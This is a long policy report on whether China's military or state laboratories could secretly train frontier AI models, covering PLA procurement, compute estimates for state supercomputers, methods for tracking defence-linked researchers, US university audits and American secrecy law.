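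The listing imposes no formal sanctions. The Pentagon has been barred from most new contracts with listed companies since 30 June, although Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) predicted little immediate effect. From 2027, the restrictions will also cover buying their products through third parties. Beijing responded on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, and a Commerce Ministry spokesperson linked the ban to the Pentagon's list, according to CISTEC. The same day, the Finance Ministry barred Chinese government buyers from buying the products of 46 American companies, many of them arms makers.

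### The case for doubting the policy's reach

Some analysts think foreign governments mistake China's plans for its achievements. In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often overstated how far the fusion policy had progressed. Chinese leaders can order ministries and companies to cooperate, but a state arms maker still has little reason to give up business to a start-up.

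The contract data partly supports this doubt. McFaul and colleagues say that reforms to open up military procurement have had mixed success, and that newer vendors still face high barriers. State-owned enterprises remain protected from competition, especially for major weapons. The researchers also cannot tell whether the fusion policy caused the rise of private suppliers, because China's technology sector grew enormously over the same period and the PLA might have bought more from it anyway.

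There is also evidence of real change. The value of the PLA's published AI awards was 12.5% higher in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they were known to have bid for, close to the 63% for state-owned enterprises. Both rates are probably too high, because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders. But private companies are clearly winning some military business, and Sichuan Tengden's drone has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

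### Does the PLA direct frontier training?

The PLA's purchases of AI products and its tuning of public models are well documented. To direct the training of a frontier model, it would have to be much more involved with the developer, perhaps by supplying classified data, paying for the computing or demanding abilities that the public version lacked.

The published contracts are too small to fund the training of a frontier model. The average award to a nontraditional vendor was about 3% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek estimated for the official training of its V3 model. Most of the vendors are small too. At least 208 of the 243 repeat winners without declared state ownership had less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest. Registered capital is an imperfect measure of a company's resources, but few firms of that size could train a frontier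 model on their own.

The PLA's interest in DeepSeek and Qwen also suggests that the units concerned had no better model of their own, because an officer with access to a stronger military model would have less reason to request servers for a public one. This is only weak evidence about the whole PLA, since a few intelligence or cyber units might have a secret model that no one else knows about.

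The closest public sign of direct involvement is the military visits to Zhipu's headquarters, but the visitors might only have wanted a product demonstration or help installing public weights. A contract that paid Zhipu for a large block of computing time, or a record that the unit received weights before their public release, would be much stronger evidence. Neither would show whether the PLA could train a frontier model without such companies, in its own institutes or a national laboratory.

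## Whether national laboratories and military institutes could train frontier models

To train a frontier model without relying on a company, the PLA or a ministry would need a state institution with enough chips and experienced engineers. At least one state-run site now seems to have the chips. The engineers are harder to find, because most of the people who have trained China's best models work for companies.

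### The candidate hosts

| Host | Who funds or runs it | Known computing | Notable model | Military ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Local and provincial government | Cloud Brain II, with a much larger successor planned | PanGu-α, 200 billion parameters, with Huawei (2021) | Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, is a founding partner |
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | Zhejiang province, which founded it with Zhejiang University and Alibaba | Includes a small network of computing satellites | An 8-billion-parameter model that runs on the satellites (2025) | Unclear |
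| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Largely public money | Unclear | Intern-S1-Pro, 1 trillion parameters (2026) | Unclear |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Unclear | Wu Dao 2.0, 1.75 trillion parameters (2021) | On an American export blacklist since March 2025, a decision it rejects |
| National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), Changsha | Central Military Commission | Builds the Tianhe supercomputers | No well-known general model | Part of the PLA |
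| Academy of Military Sciences, Beijing | Central Military Commission | Unclear | ChatBIT, tuned from Meta's Llama (2024) | Part of the PLA |
| National supercomputing centres | Central and local government, with some company money | LineShine in Shenzhen; a 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou | Mostly scientific models | Washington blacklisted several in 2021, including Shenzhen and Zhengzhou |

The number of people at each laboratory or institute who have trained a large model from start to finish matters more than total headcount. No public figures exist for how many have that experience.

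Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest recent record. On 4 February 2026 it openly released Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model that uses about 22 billion parameters at a time, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory's technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), describes a general model that can also handle more than 100 specialised scientific tasks. Training a model of that design on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the compute limit in the draft export rules. The laboratory built the earlier Intern-S1 on Alibaba's open Qwen3, so it also had help from a company's work.

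Peng Cheng's computing plans are better documented than its recent models. In 2020 it was building Cloud Brain II with Huawei and hoped to reach 1,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, had announced Cloud Brain III, which would use Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and reach up to 16,000 petaflops. The laboratory expected to open it by early 2025, but it is unclear whether it reached that size. Peng Cheng did not start out as a place for secret work. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, Gao (2020) told an international audience that the laboratory's models should be open source.

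The military institutes have shown much less capability. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions had made ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a small company could also have done.

The supercomputing centres mainly serve other people's research. The Zhengzhou centre, for example, helped a provincial institute build a model for finding mineral deposits, according to Henan Daily.

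### How China's fastest supercomputers disappeared from view

China has already kept some of its most powerful state computers out of public rankings, but outsiders learned about them anyway. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using test results that operators submit. Chinese machines led the list from 2013 to 2017, the last of them being Sunway TaihuLight, which ran at 93 petaflops.

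After that, China's fastest new machines did not appear on the Top500 list. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to around 2021, and The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. The dates probably differ because the operators of smaller systems kept submitting results. Chik noted in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that China still had more machines on the list than any other country in 2022.

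That year a Chinese scientist said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade friction with the United States, according to SCMP's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. By then, the US government had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, speculated that China feared further restrictions if it took first place (Ling, *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). Even China's own list of its top 100 machines left out the fastest ones.

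But the scientists who used these machines kept publishing. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) described a new Sunway machine that simulated a quantum circuit at 1.2 exaflops in single precision and 4.4 exaflops in mixed single and half precision. The team wanted to show that a non-quantum computer could do in 304 seconds a task that Google had used to demonstrate its quantum chip's advantage. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing research. It also showed foreigners that China had an exascale machine, months before the first American one appeared on the TOP500.

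Other papers revealed Tianhe-3, even though a military university, NUDT, built it. Dongarra said in 2023 that such papers had given experts a general idea of the machines' designs and abilities. The Next Platform cautions that the authors chose which applications to report and had good reason to pick the ones that ran well.

Papers also described LineShine, the supercomputer that returned China to the top of the TOP500 list, before it was ranked. In August 2025, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reported tests on a 256-node "LS pilot system" with a Chinese processor called the LX2. In April 2026, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) named the full machine and described its 20,480 nodes. LineShine entered the list in first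 place two months later, with 2.198 exaflops (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), and was still first in November (Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). Tom's Hardware suggests that China could disclose the machine with little risk because the design is entirely domestic, which leaves Washington little to cut off.

This history is encouraging for anyone trying to find hidden AI work, but it is a biased sample. Chinese institutions withheld a test result while letting researchers publish the science. If a machine had run only classified jobs, nobody would have written a prize paper about it, and outsiders would not know that their count had missed it.

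A well-known supercomputer can also do secret work. The American government uses El Capitan, now second on the list, to maintain its nuclear weapons, and the public can look up the machine's speed but not what it has calculated.

### How many chips a run of 10^26 operations needs

The draft export rules use 10^26 training operations as one of their limits, so it is a convenient size to assume for a large frontier run. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 8 × 10^14 operations a second, and training achieves 35% of this because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

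- Useful speed of one chip: 8 × 10^14 × 0.35 = 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second
- Seconds in 90 days: about 7.78 × 10^6
- Work one chip does in 90 days: about 2.18 × 10^21 operations
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (2.18 × 10^21) ≈ 46,000

The peak speed is about right for Huawei's Ascend 910C at 16-bit precision. The 35% may be slightly high, since *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei achieved 30% when it trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

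The totals would be different with other Chinese chips. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Huawei showed a unit of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips that delivers 1 exaflop at 8-bit precision (杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). That is about 10^15 operations a second per chip, and probably half as much at 16 bits. Zhou and colleagues also used the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), whose accelerators each peak at 4.7 × 10^14 operations a second.

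| Chip | Peak operations per second | Chips for 90 days at 35% use | At 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 46,000 | 54,000 |
| Ascend 950, 8-bit | 10^15 | 37,000 | 43,000 |
| CNIS accelerator, 16-bit | 4.7 × 10^14 | 78,000 | 91,000 |

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a reasonable allowance that includes a share of the servers and network, the 46,000 Ascend 910C chips would draw about 69 megawatts. Very efficient liquid cooling would add about 4%, but a more ordinary data centre might add 30%, so the whole site would need roughly 70 to 90 megawatts, compared with the 42 megawatts that LineShine draws.

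### Could any known state machine do it?

The next table applies the same 35% to the peak 16-bit speeds of machines that Chinese institutions have described or planned.

| Machine | Peak speed in exaflops | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tecorigin | 1.3 | 2,500 |
| New Sunway | 5.7 | 580 |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | 11 | 300 |
| Cloud Brain III, Shenzhen, as planned | 16 | 210 |
| CNIS | 21 | 160 |
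| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | about 49 | 70 |

Tecorigin, which *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes, would need about seven years, even though it has more than 4,000 AI accelerators.

The conventional supercomputers would probably do worse than the table suggests. A Tsinghua-led team showed some years ago that the new Sunway could train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, but at little more than 1 exaflop. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about three years. LineShine has no separate AI chips. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives its figure of 11 exaflops, but it reached only 7.92 exaflops on a test closer to AI work, which placed it fourth in the world. That ranking overstates its standing, because most of the big American cloud companies do not enter their AI machines.

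CNIS looks better suited to training frontier models. It has about 45,000 accelerators, and Zhou and colleagues trained a scientific model across all of them. It is unclear who runs CNIS.

The most capable site in the table is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, part of a national computing network that the Ministry of Science and Technology guides. Sugon built it with Chinese chips. It had 60,000 of them in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), and 100,000 by July. Its speed in the table is an estimate based on Sugon's 10,240-chip building block, which delivers more than 5 exaflops (李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*). Sugon did not specify the precision, but it is probably 16-bit, because the speed per chip is close to that of the CNIS accelerators.

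The Zhengzhou cluster could in theory finish the run in ten weeks, but nobody has yet trained a large model well on all of it. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at Sugon, told Xinhua's China Securities Journal in July that no model could yet use 100,000 chips, and that engineering problems would limit the gain even if someone tried. Leading Chinese AI companies had completed full pre-training runs on about 10,000 chips. At that scale, 10^26 operations would take almost two years.

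A state host might not need 10^26 operations, though. In 90 days, about 10,000 Sugon chips could perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly what Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may have needed. What Sugon's customers have already done in Zhengzhou puts training a model of that size within reach. A little over 6,000 Ascend 910C chips could do the same training in the same time.

### What state hosts have in their favour

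The government can give a laboratory chips without asking for a return, whereas a start-up that set aside thousands of chips for a model it could never sell would soon have to justify the decision to its investors. AI computing is in short supply in China. In Shenzhen, customers took all the first-phase capacity of a new Ascend 910C cluster, and its chips were in use 92% of the time (DIGITIMES).

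NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences are also used to secrecy, with vetted staff and closed premises already in place. They have no paying users to attract, and their work comes under the military's own secrecy rules, so they would avoid disputes with a company over trade secrets.

The civilian laboratories and supercomputing centres have less of this advantage. Their researchers build careers on papers and open releases. According to Dongarra, fourteen teams used LineShine for work they submitted for Gordon Bell prizes in 2026. The Zhengzhou cluster is meant to serve research institutes, universities, companies and individuals (Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware*). A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would occupy about three-quarters of its chips, and other users would notice longer waits, though they might not learn why. A run on 10,000 chips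 would be much easier to schedule.

### Engineers, chips and users

Chinese developers have had more trouble replacing Nvidia hardware with domestic chips in training than in running finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Huawei's and Sugon's training runs suggest this obstacle is shrinking. Software such as the Nanhu Computing Framework, which the World Internet Conference (2025) promoted, is also making it easier to mix chips from several makers.

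Experience is harder to buy. Published papers explain how a successful model works, but engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot know which designs failed and what to do when a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong. The companies can offer them shares, work on famous products and frequent chances to train another model. A military institute can offer security and patriotic work, which will attract some good engineers, but it would have to recruit a whole team without the public results that help companies attract people.

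A secret model would also have few users. Millions of users show companies where their models fail, and the companies can use that knowledge in the next round of training. Several thousand officers would ask fewer questions, on a narrower range of subjects. Having few users matters less for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers.

Open weights make up for some of these weaknesses. A state laboratory could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further on secret data, which would put it near the frontier without having to do most of the work itself. Getting ahead of the public models would be much harder, because the laboratory would have to solve problems that have no published solutions.

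On this evidence, the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences could fine-tune a strong open model but are unlikely to train a better one from scratch. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a better chance because it has already produced a trillion-parameter model, but it has usually published its work.

### A company team inside a classified project

A ministry that lacked engineers could borrow them from an AI company. It might sign a secrecy agreement with the company, vet 50 of its staff and move them to a state cluster, while their colleagues kept releasing public models. The team would bring its code and its experience of failed training runs. If the company also let the team start from an unreleased model, the project could begin ahead of anything outsiders had seen.

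State institutions and companies already work together openly in this way. Peng Cheng trained large models with both Huawei and Baidu in 2021, and leading AI companies have used Sugon's machine. More recently, Huawei, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and two other Shenzhen institutes further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips, updating every weight, which is far more demanding than adding a small layer on top. None of these projects is known to have been classified, but they show that the technical cooperation is routine. A secret version would mainly need vetting, contracts and a closed part of the cluster.

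Losing 50 people would delay the next model at a company as small as DeepSeek was in early 2025, though Alibaba could spare that many more easily. Some engineers might refuse the secrecy duties that came with the work. A leak could bring American sanctions and drive away foreign customers, which is a serious risk for a company that is telling an American court it does no military work. Managers would therefore have reasons to resist, but a direct request from the leadership would be hard to turn down.

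There is no public evidence that such a project exists. It is still the most plausible way for the Chinese state to get a secret model better than the public ones, because it would combine state chips and secrecy with the people who know how to train frontier models. A general-purpose model from Shanghai AI Laboratory that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro in independent tests would weaken that judgement, especially if the laboratory had trained it from scratch.

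## Tracking defence-linked AI researchers through publications and universities

If a Chinese AI company lent 50 engineers to a classified project, their names would probably stop appearing on new papers. Analysts abroad can look for these gaps and for earlier signs, such as a post at a defence university or a grant from an intelligence agency. They work from published records, so they avoid most of the legal risk of questioning people in China.

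### The Seven Sons

The Seven Sons of National Defence are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. All seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry through an agency called SASTIND.

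According to Joske's (2019) *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), more than 10,000 graduates of the Seven Sons universities joined the defence research sector each year. They made up just under 30% of the graduates who found jobs, and among new PhDs the share was as high as half. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* gives a lower number, based on 2019 employment data for 45 elite universities. State-owned arms makers hired 6,000 graduates of those universities that year, about 4,500 of them from the Seven Sons. CSET counted only direct hires by those companies, which probably explains the difference.

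About half of the seven universities' research spending went to defence. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 1.97 billion yuan on defence research in 2018, not far below the Australian defence department's whole science and technology budget. All seven could take part in top-secret weapons work, and CSET found that they were among the leading winners of the PLA's published AI contracts. In November 2025, however, the PLA barred three of the seven from bidding over alleged bid-rigging, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025).

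Many other universities also do defence work. By November 2017, more than 150 had credentials for classified weapons projects, and CSET concluded that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have at least some connection to the defence industry.

### The university tracker

ASPI launched its *China Defence Universities Tracker* in November 2019 with funding from the US State Department. It expanded the database in 2021 and again in September 2025. The tracker now has 186 entries, including civilian universities, PLA institutions, schools run by the police and state security, and the 12 big state arms makers.

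Most entries in the tracker have a risk rating of low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how many defence laboratories and research topics an institution has, which agency supervises it, how closely it works with arms makers, and whether anyone has linked it to espionage or export violations. Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, is rated "very high" and has top-secret credentials, while Peking University is rated "high" and has credentials one level lower. In 2019, 43 of the tracker's 87 civilian universities were rated high or very high.

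ASPI also adjusts some ratings case by case, so a user needs to read the reasons as well as the rating. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* explains that Shanghai University rates high partly because of its links to China's territorial claims at sea, which have little to do with who is training AI models.

ASPI last added material to the tracker in November 2026. In September it added 16 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including those for automation, computing technology and software, although it does not rate the academy's institutes. But some of the tracker's evidence is old and nobody can update it. After the tracker launched in 2019, Chinese universities and agencies deleted some of the web pages that ASPI had cited, and in some cases the dead link is the last public trace of a university's clearance level. Most profiles are also now behind a paywall.

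### Following people through their papers

ASPI says the tracker is not a tool for profiling individuals. Analysts who want to follow people rather than institutions use publication records, usually working in roughly the following order.

1. They download records from databases such as Web of Science, Scopus or OpenAlex. Each record gives a paper's authors and usually their employers and funders.
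2. They work out which papers belong to the same person by comparing email addresses, subjects, regular co-authors and, where available, the Chinese characters of the name.
3. They match employers and funders against lists of defence institutions. Grant numbers in the acknowledgements can reveal defence money behind a paper whose authors all work at civilian universities.
4. They map co-authors. Someone who publishes repeatedly with a missile institute is of more interest than someone who shared one paper with 40 other people.
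5. They put each person's papers in date order, which shows moves between universities, companies and military institutes. CVs and conference biographies fill in some of the gaps.
6. They look for people who published steadily and then stopped.

A British case shows why funders matter. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that more than 100 academics at British universities had contributed to projects funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. According to *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 said the institute exists mainly to fund research that helps China's Ministry of State Security to spy, and that the projects included AI. China's embassy called this a fabrication. Checking only where the academics worked would not have revealed their link to the institute.

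It is stronger evidence of secret work when a whole team stops publishing than when one researcher does, because individuals often change jobs, fall ill or become managers. Suppose 12 engineers often publish together, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year for ordinary reasons. If their decisions were independent, the chance of eight or more stopping in the same year would be about three in a million. In practice they are not independent, since a start-up might hire the whole team and forbid them to publish. An analyst would then need job records to find out whether the team had joined a secretive employer or a secret project, because China's travel limits have made absence from conferences a poor guide.

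### What recent studies found

In December 2025, the consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation published the largest recent AI-specific count. They found that two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, had written almost 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The Shanghai institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trained Intern-S1-Pro. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* lists MIT, Stanford, Harvard, Princeton, Oxford and University College London among the partners. Fox News reported that both laboratories have direct ties to the state arms maker CETC. The reported ties are a reason to look harder at Zhejiang Lab, but the total includes all joint papers, whether or not they have any military use.

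Reuters provides more useful evidence because it examined what the papers contained. In July 2026 it reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that this technique, called distillation, lets them build small specialised models that run locally without the computing a frontier model needs. This is consistent with PLA tenders, which also show military units adapting other people's models. The review does not cover work that the researchers' superiors would not let them publish.

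Other American studies cover all of science. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, counted about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners, just over half of them linked to China's defence research and industry. The Center for Research Security and Integrity (CRSI) searched papers from January 2019 to July 2025 for joint work with Chinese defence laboratories. *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* (Li, 2026) reports that the search found nearly 1,800 papers and nearly $1 billion in federal grants. The $1 billion went to the American partners, so it does not measure what the Chinese laboratories received. CRSI (2026) concedes that separating national defence laboratories from others that do defence research may be "a semantic exercise".

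Some links in this kind of research are very weak. For example, a US Air Force report on Western cooperation with Chinese military laboratories included the Australian National University's participation in a 2024 conference on unmanned systems, according to The Nightly's *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing*.

### Where the method goes wrong

A Chinese name loses its characters and tones when written in Latin letters, so thousands of people can appear as "Wei Zhang". Software may merge two of them and credit a civilian researcher with a military engineer's papers. It may also split one person into two records, which can hide a move from a company to a military institute.

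The employer data has gaps too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, drew on OpenAlex. The affiliations attached to papers apparently covered only about 35% of those whose first or last author had a Chinese name. Adding each author's recorded employer for the year of publication raised coverage to about 84%. Filling the remaining gaps by guessing from names would be a mistake, because 11.5% of the 48,129 papers in the study's main sample had a first or last author with a Chinese name but no Chinese employer on record.

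Military units also publish under other names. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* gives "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute" as an alias of a PLA information warfare university, and "Central South CAD Center" as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. Such lists help only with aliases that someone has already discovered. Joske found that many defence laboratories at civilian universities leave the word "defence" out of their English names.

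Some authors leave out their military employer. Joske's earlier research found that the PLA sent more than 2,500 scientists to foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, and SBS's *Chinese military researchers work undercover in Australian unis* reported that some of them hid their affiliations. Civilian authors may be listed under an employer they have left, because a paper can come out long after the work was done. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) describes co-authorship as an indirect trace that appears only after a publication lag.

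Foreigners can also see less of China's research literature than before. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign institutions' access to collections that included dissertations and conference papers. Dissertations are a serious loss for tracking researchers because they often name the supervisor, the laboratory and the project that funded the work.

Classified research is the hardest to track because the researchers need clearance to publish anything. A PLA institute could recruit a gifted student straight from university, and with no earlier publication record, nobody would notice that the student had stopped publishing. The method works best on people who were already well known before they moved into classified work.

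### A worked example of false alarms

Even a good filter mostly flags the wrong people when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose that 20,000 people in China publish regularly on AI, and that 200 of them (1%) do classified AI work. An analyst builds a filter from employers, funders and co-authors. It catches 90% of the 200 and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. The share of flagged people who really do classified work is then:

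(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The analyst might then keep only those who have published nothing for two years. Suppose this is true of 60% of the people doing classified work and 20% of the others.

| | Classified work | No classified work | Share doing classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 180 | 990 | 15% |
| Flagged and silent for two years | 108 | 198 | 35% |

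After both tests, about two-thirds of the people on the list are still innocent, and the analyst has missed 92 of the 200. The real result could be worse, because this calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, and people with defence ties may publish less even when none of their work is secret.

A much larger share of flags is correct when the analyst starts with a group in which classified work is more common. Take 2,000 researchers at known defence laboratories, of whom 200 do classified AI work. The first filter would flag 180 of those and 90 others, so two-thirds of the flags would be correct. For the same reason, following a few hundred leading engineers makes more sense than following everyone in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, puts the technical staff of the top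 AI companies at about 5,000 and the number critical to frontier work probably in the hundreds. Analysts could check a few hundred people by hand. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and screening them with a 5% error rate would produce roughly 3,500 false alarms.

The Pentagon plans to use AI to screen professors it funds for ties to China. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that experts warn the software could confuse different kinds of partnership and so hide real espionage, unless humans make the final judgement.

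### The 2026 audits of American universities

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties with foreign institutions on its Section 1286 list. The list, named after a section of a 2018 defence law, covers institutions that the Pentagon thinks may misuse research funded by the US government. The version published in July 2026 has 130 entries, of which 88 are Chinese according to Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. It includes all of the Seven Sons.

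The Department of War gave the 30 universities two weeks, until 31 August, to review their joint research and funding, assess whether any of it exposed sensitive or export-controlled work, and end problematic partnerships. Those that did not comply risked losing federal research money. The Pentagon did not name the universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). Physics World noted that the Pentagon gave no reason for choosing them.

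In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of which were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list. The total does not show how many of these ties concerned AI or whether any had helped the PLA.

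The list's coverage is also odd if the concern is secret frontier AI. It includes dozens of military academies, among them several medical schools, but not Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab or Shanghai AI Laboratory. A university could satisfy the audit and keep working with the civilian state laboratories that have the most experience with large models.

### Is affiliation good evidence of military work?

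Critics of the audits object that working at a listed university, or with someone who does, is weak evidence of what a person researches. Joske's own figures partly support them. He cites a Chinese estimate that more than half of the academics at the Seven Sons had been involved in defence projects, which may leave a large minority who had not. About 70% of the universities' graduates who found jobs went to work outside the defence sector.

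Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, complained to the Associated Press that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without evidence. Her council helped create the original list, and she worried that universities would be held liable for partnerships formed before the list existed. In ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), Yaqiu Wang accepted that Chinese espionage is a real threat but argued that it should not lead to the wrongful persecution of Chinese scientists and students.

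John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, disagrees, saying that research partnerships with bodies linked to the Party and the PLA present "undeniable national security risks" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Past cases give his view some support. Joske identified at least 15 civilian universities with links to espionage, export violations or China's nuclear weapons programme, and found that universities with strong military ties were over-represented among them. Four of the Seven Sons had been implicated in espionage or export cases.

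Affiliation is therefore a sensible way to choose which institutions to examine more closely, but it is weak evidence about an individual researcher. The Department of War's (2026) funding rules partly reflect this. They bar the department from funding active research with a listed institution. If an applicant has only co-written a paper with someone from one in the past five years, officials must ask for steps to reduce the risk, but may not refuse the grant for that reason alone. After studying the seven universities' publications, Murphy (2024) similarly argues in *The Seven Sons of National Defense* that working with them carries higher risks, but that American universities should not rule out every collaboration.

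Broad cuts to research ties also make Chinese AI harder to track, because joint papers put Chinese researchers' names, employers and funders into databases that foreigners can search. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026) said the erosion of these ties harms both countries.

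## How Chinese secrecy powers compare with those of the United States

The Pentagon's university audits cut research ties without classifying anything. The US government also has stronger powers to classify information, block patents, treat nuclear data as secret from the moment someone produces it, and stop technology from reaching foreigners. If these powers reach about as far as China's, Chinese law is a poor explanation for any future secrecy in Chinese AI, and rivalry between the two governments is a better one.

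### Classification by executive order

The United States has no general secrecy statute like China's. Presidents set the rules by executive order, and Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*, set the current ones, usually called Executive Order 13526. They were still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, oversees classification across the government.)

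American officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and officials must be able to identify or describe the damage a leak would do. One category, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", is nearly as broad as China's science and technology category. But the US classification order defines national security as defence and foreign relations, so officials cannot classify information purely to protect a commercial advantage. China's 2015 science rules let officials classify research to protect the country's competitiveness.

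The condition on ownership and control is the most important limit for AI. A training method that a company developed with its own money does not meet it, however dangerous the method might be. But if a contractor or grant holder produces something that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

Under the US order, anyone who turns classified material into something new must carry over its classification markings. The order's definition of this work includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. The definition does not mention model weights, but this phrase fits a model trained on secret files better than China's list of summarising, combining and elaborating does.

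The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, but under the order this rule creates no rights a court can review. People with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of senior officials, whose rulings only the president can overturn. More than 1,200 appeals are waiting, according to ISOO, over half of them because agencies missed their own deadlines, so an AI method could be obsolete before the panel rules on its classification.

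### Secret patents and nuclear data

Two American statutes apply to research that the government neither paid for nor owns. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold both the application and the patent, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). An order lasts one year, but officials can keep renewing it.

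At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 U.S. invention secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures compiled in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a discussion of these orders, gives a later total of 6,543.

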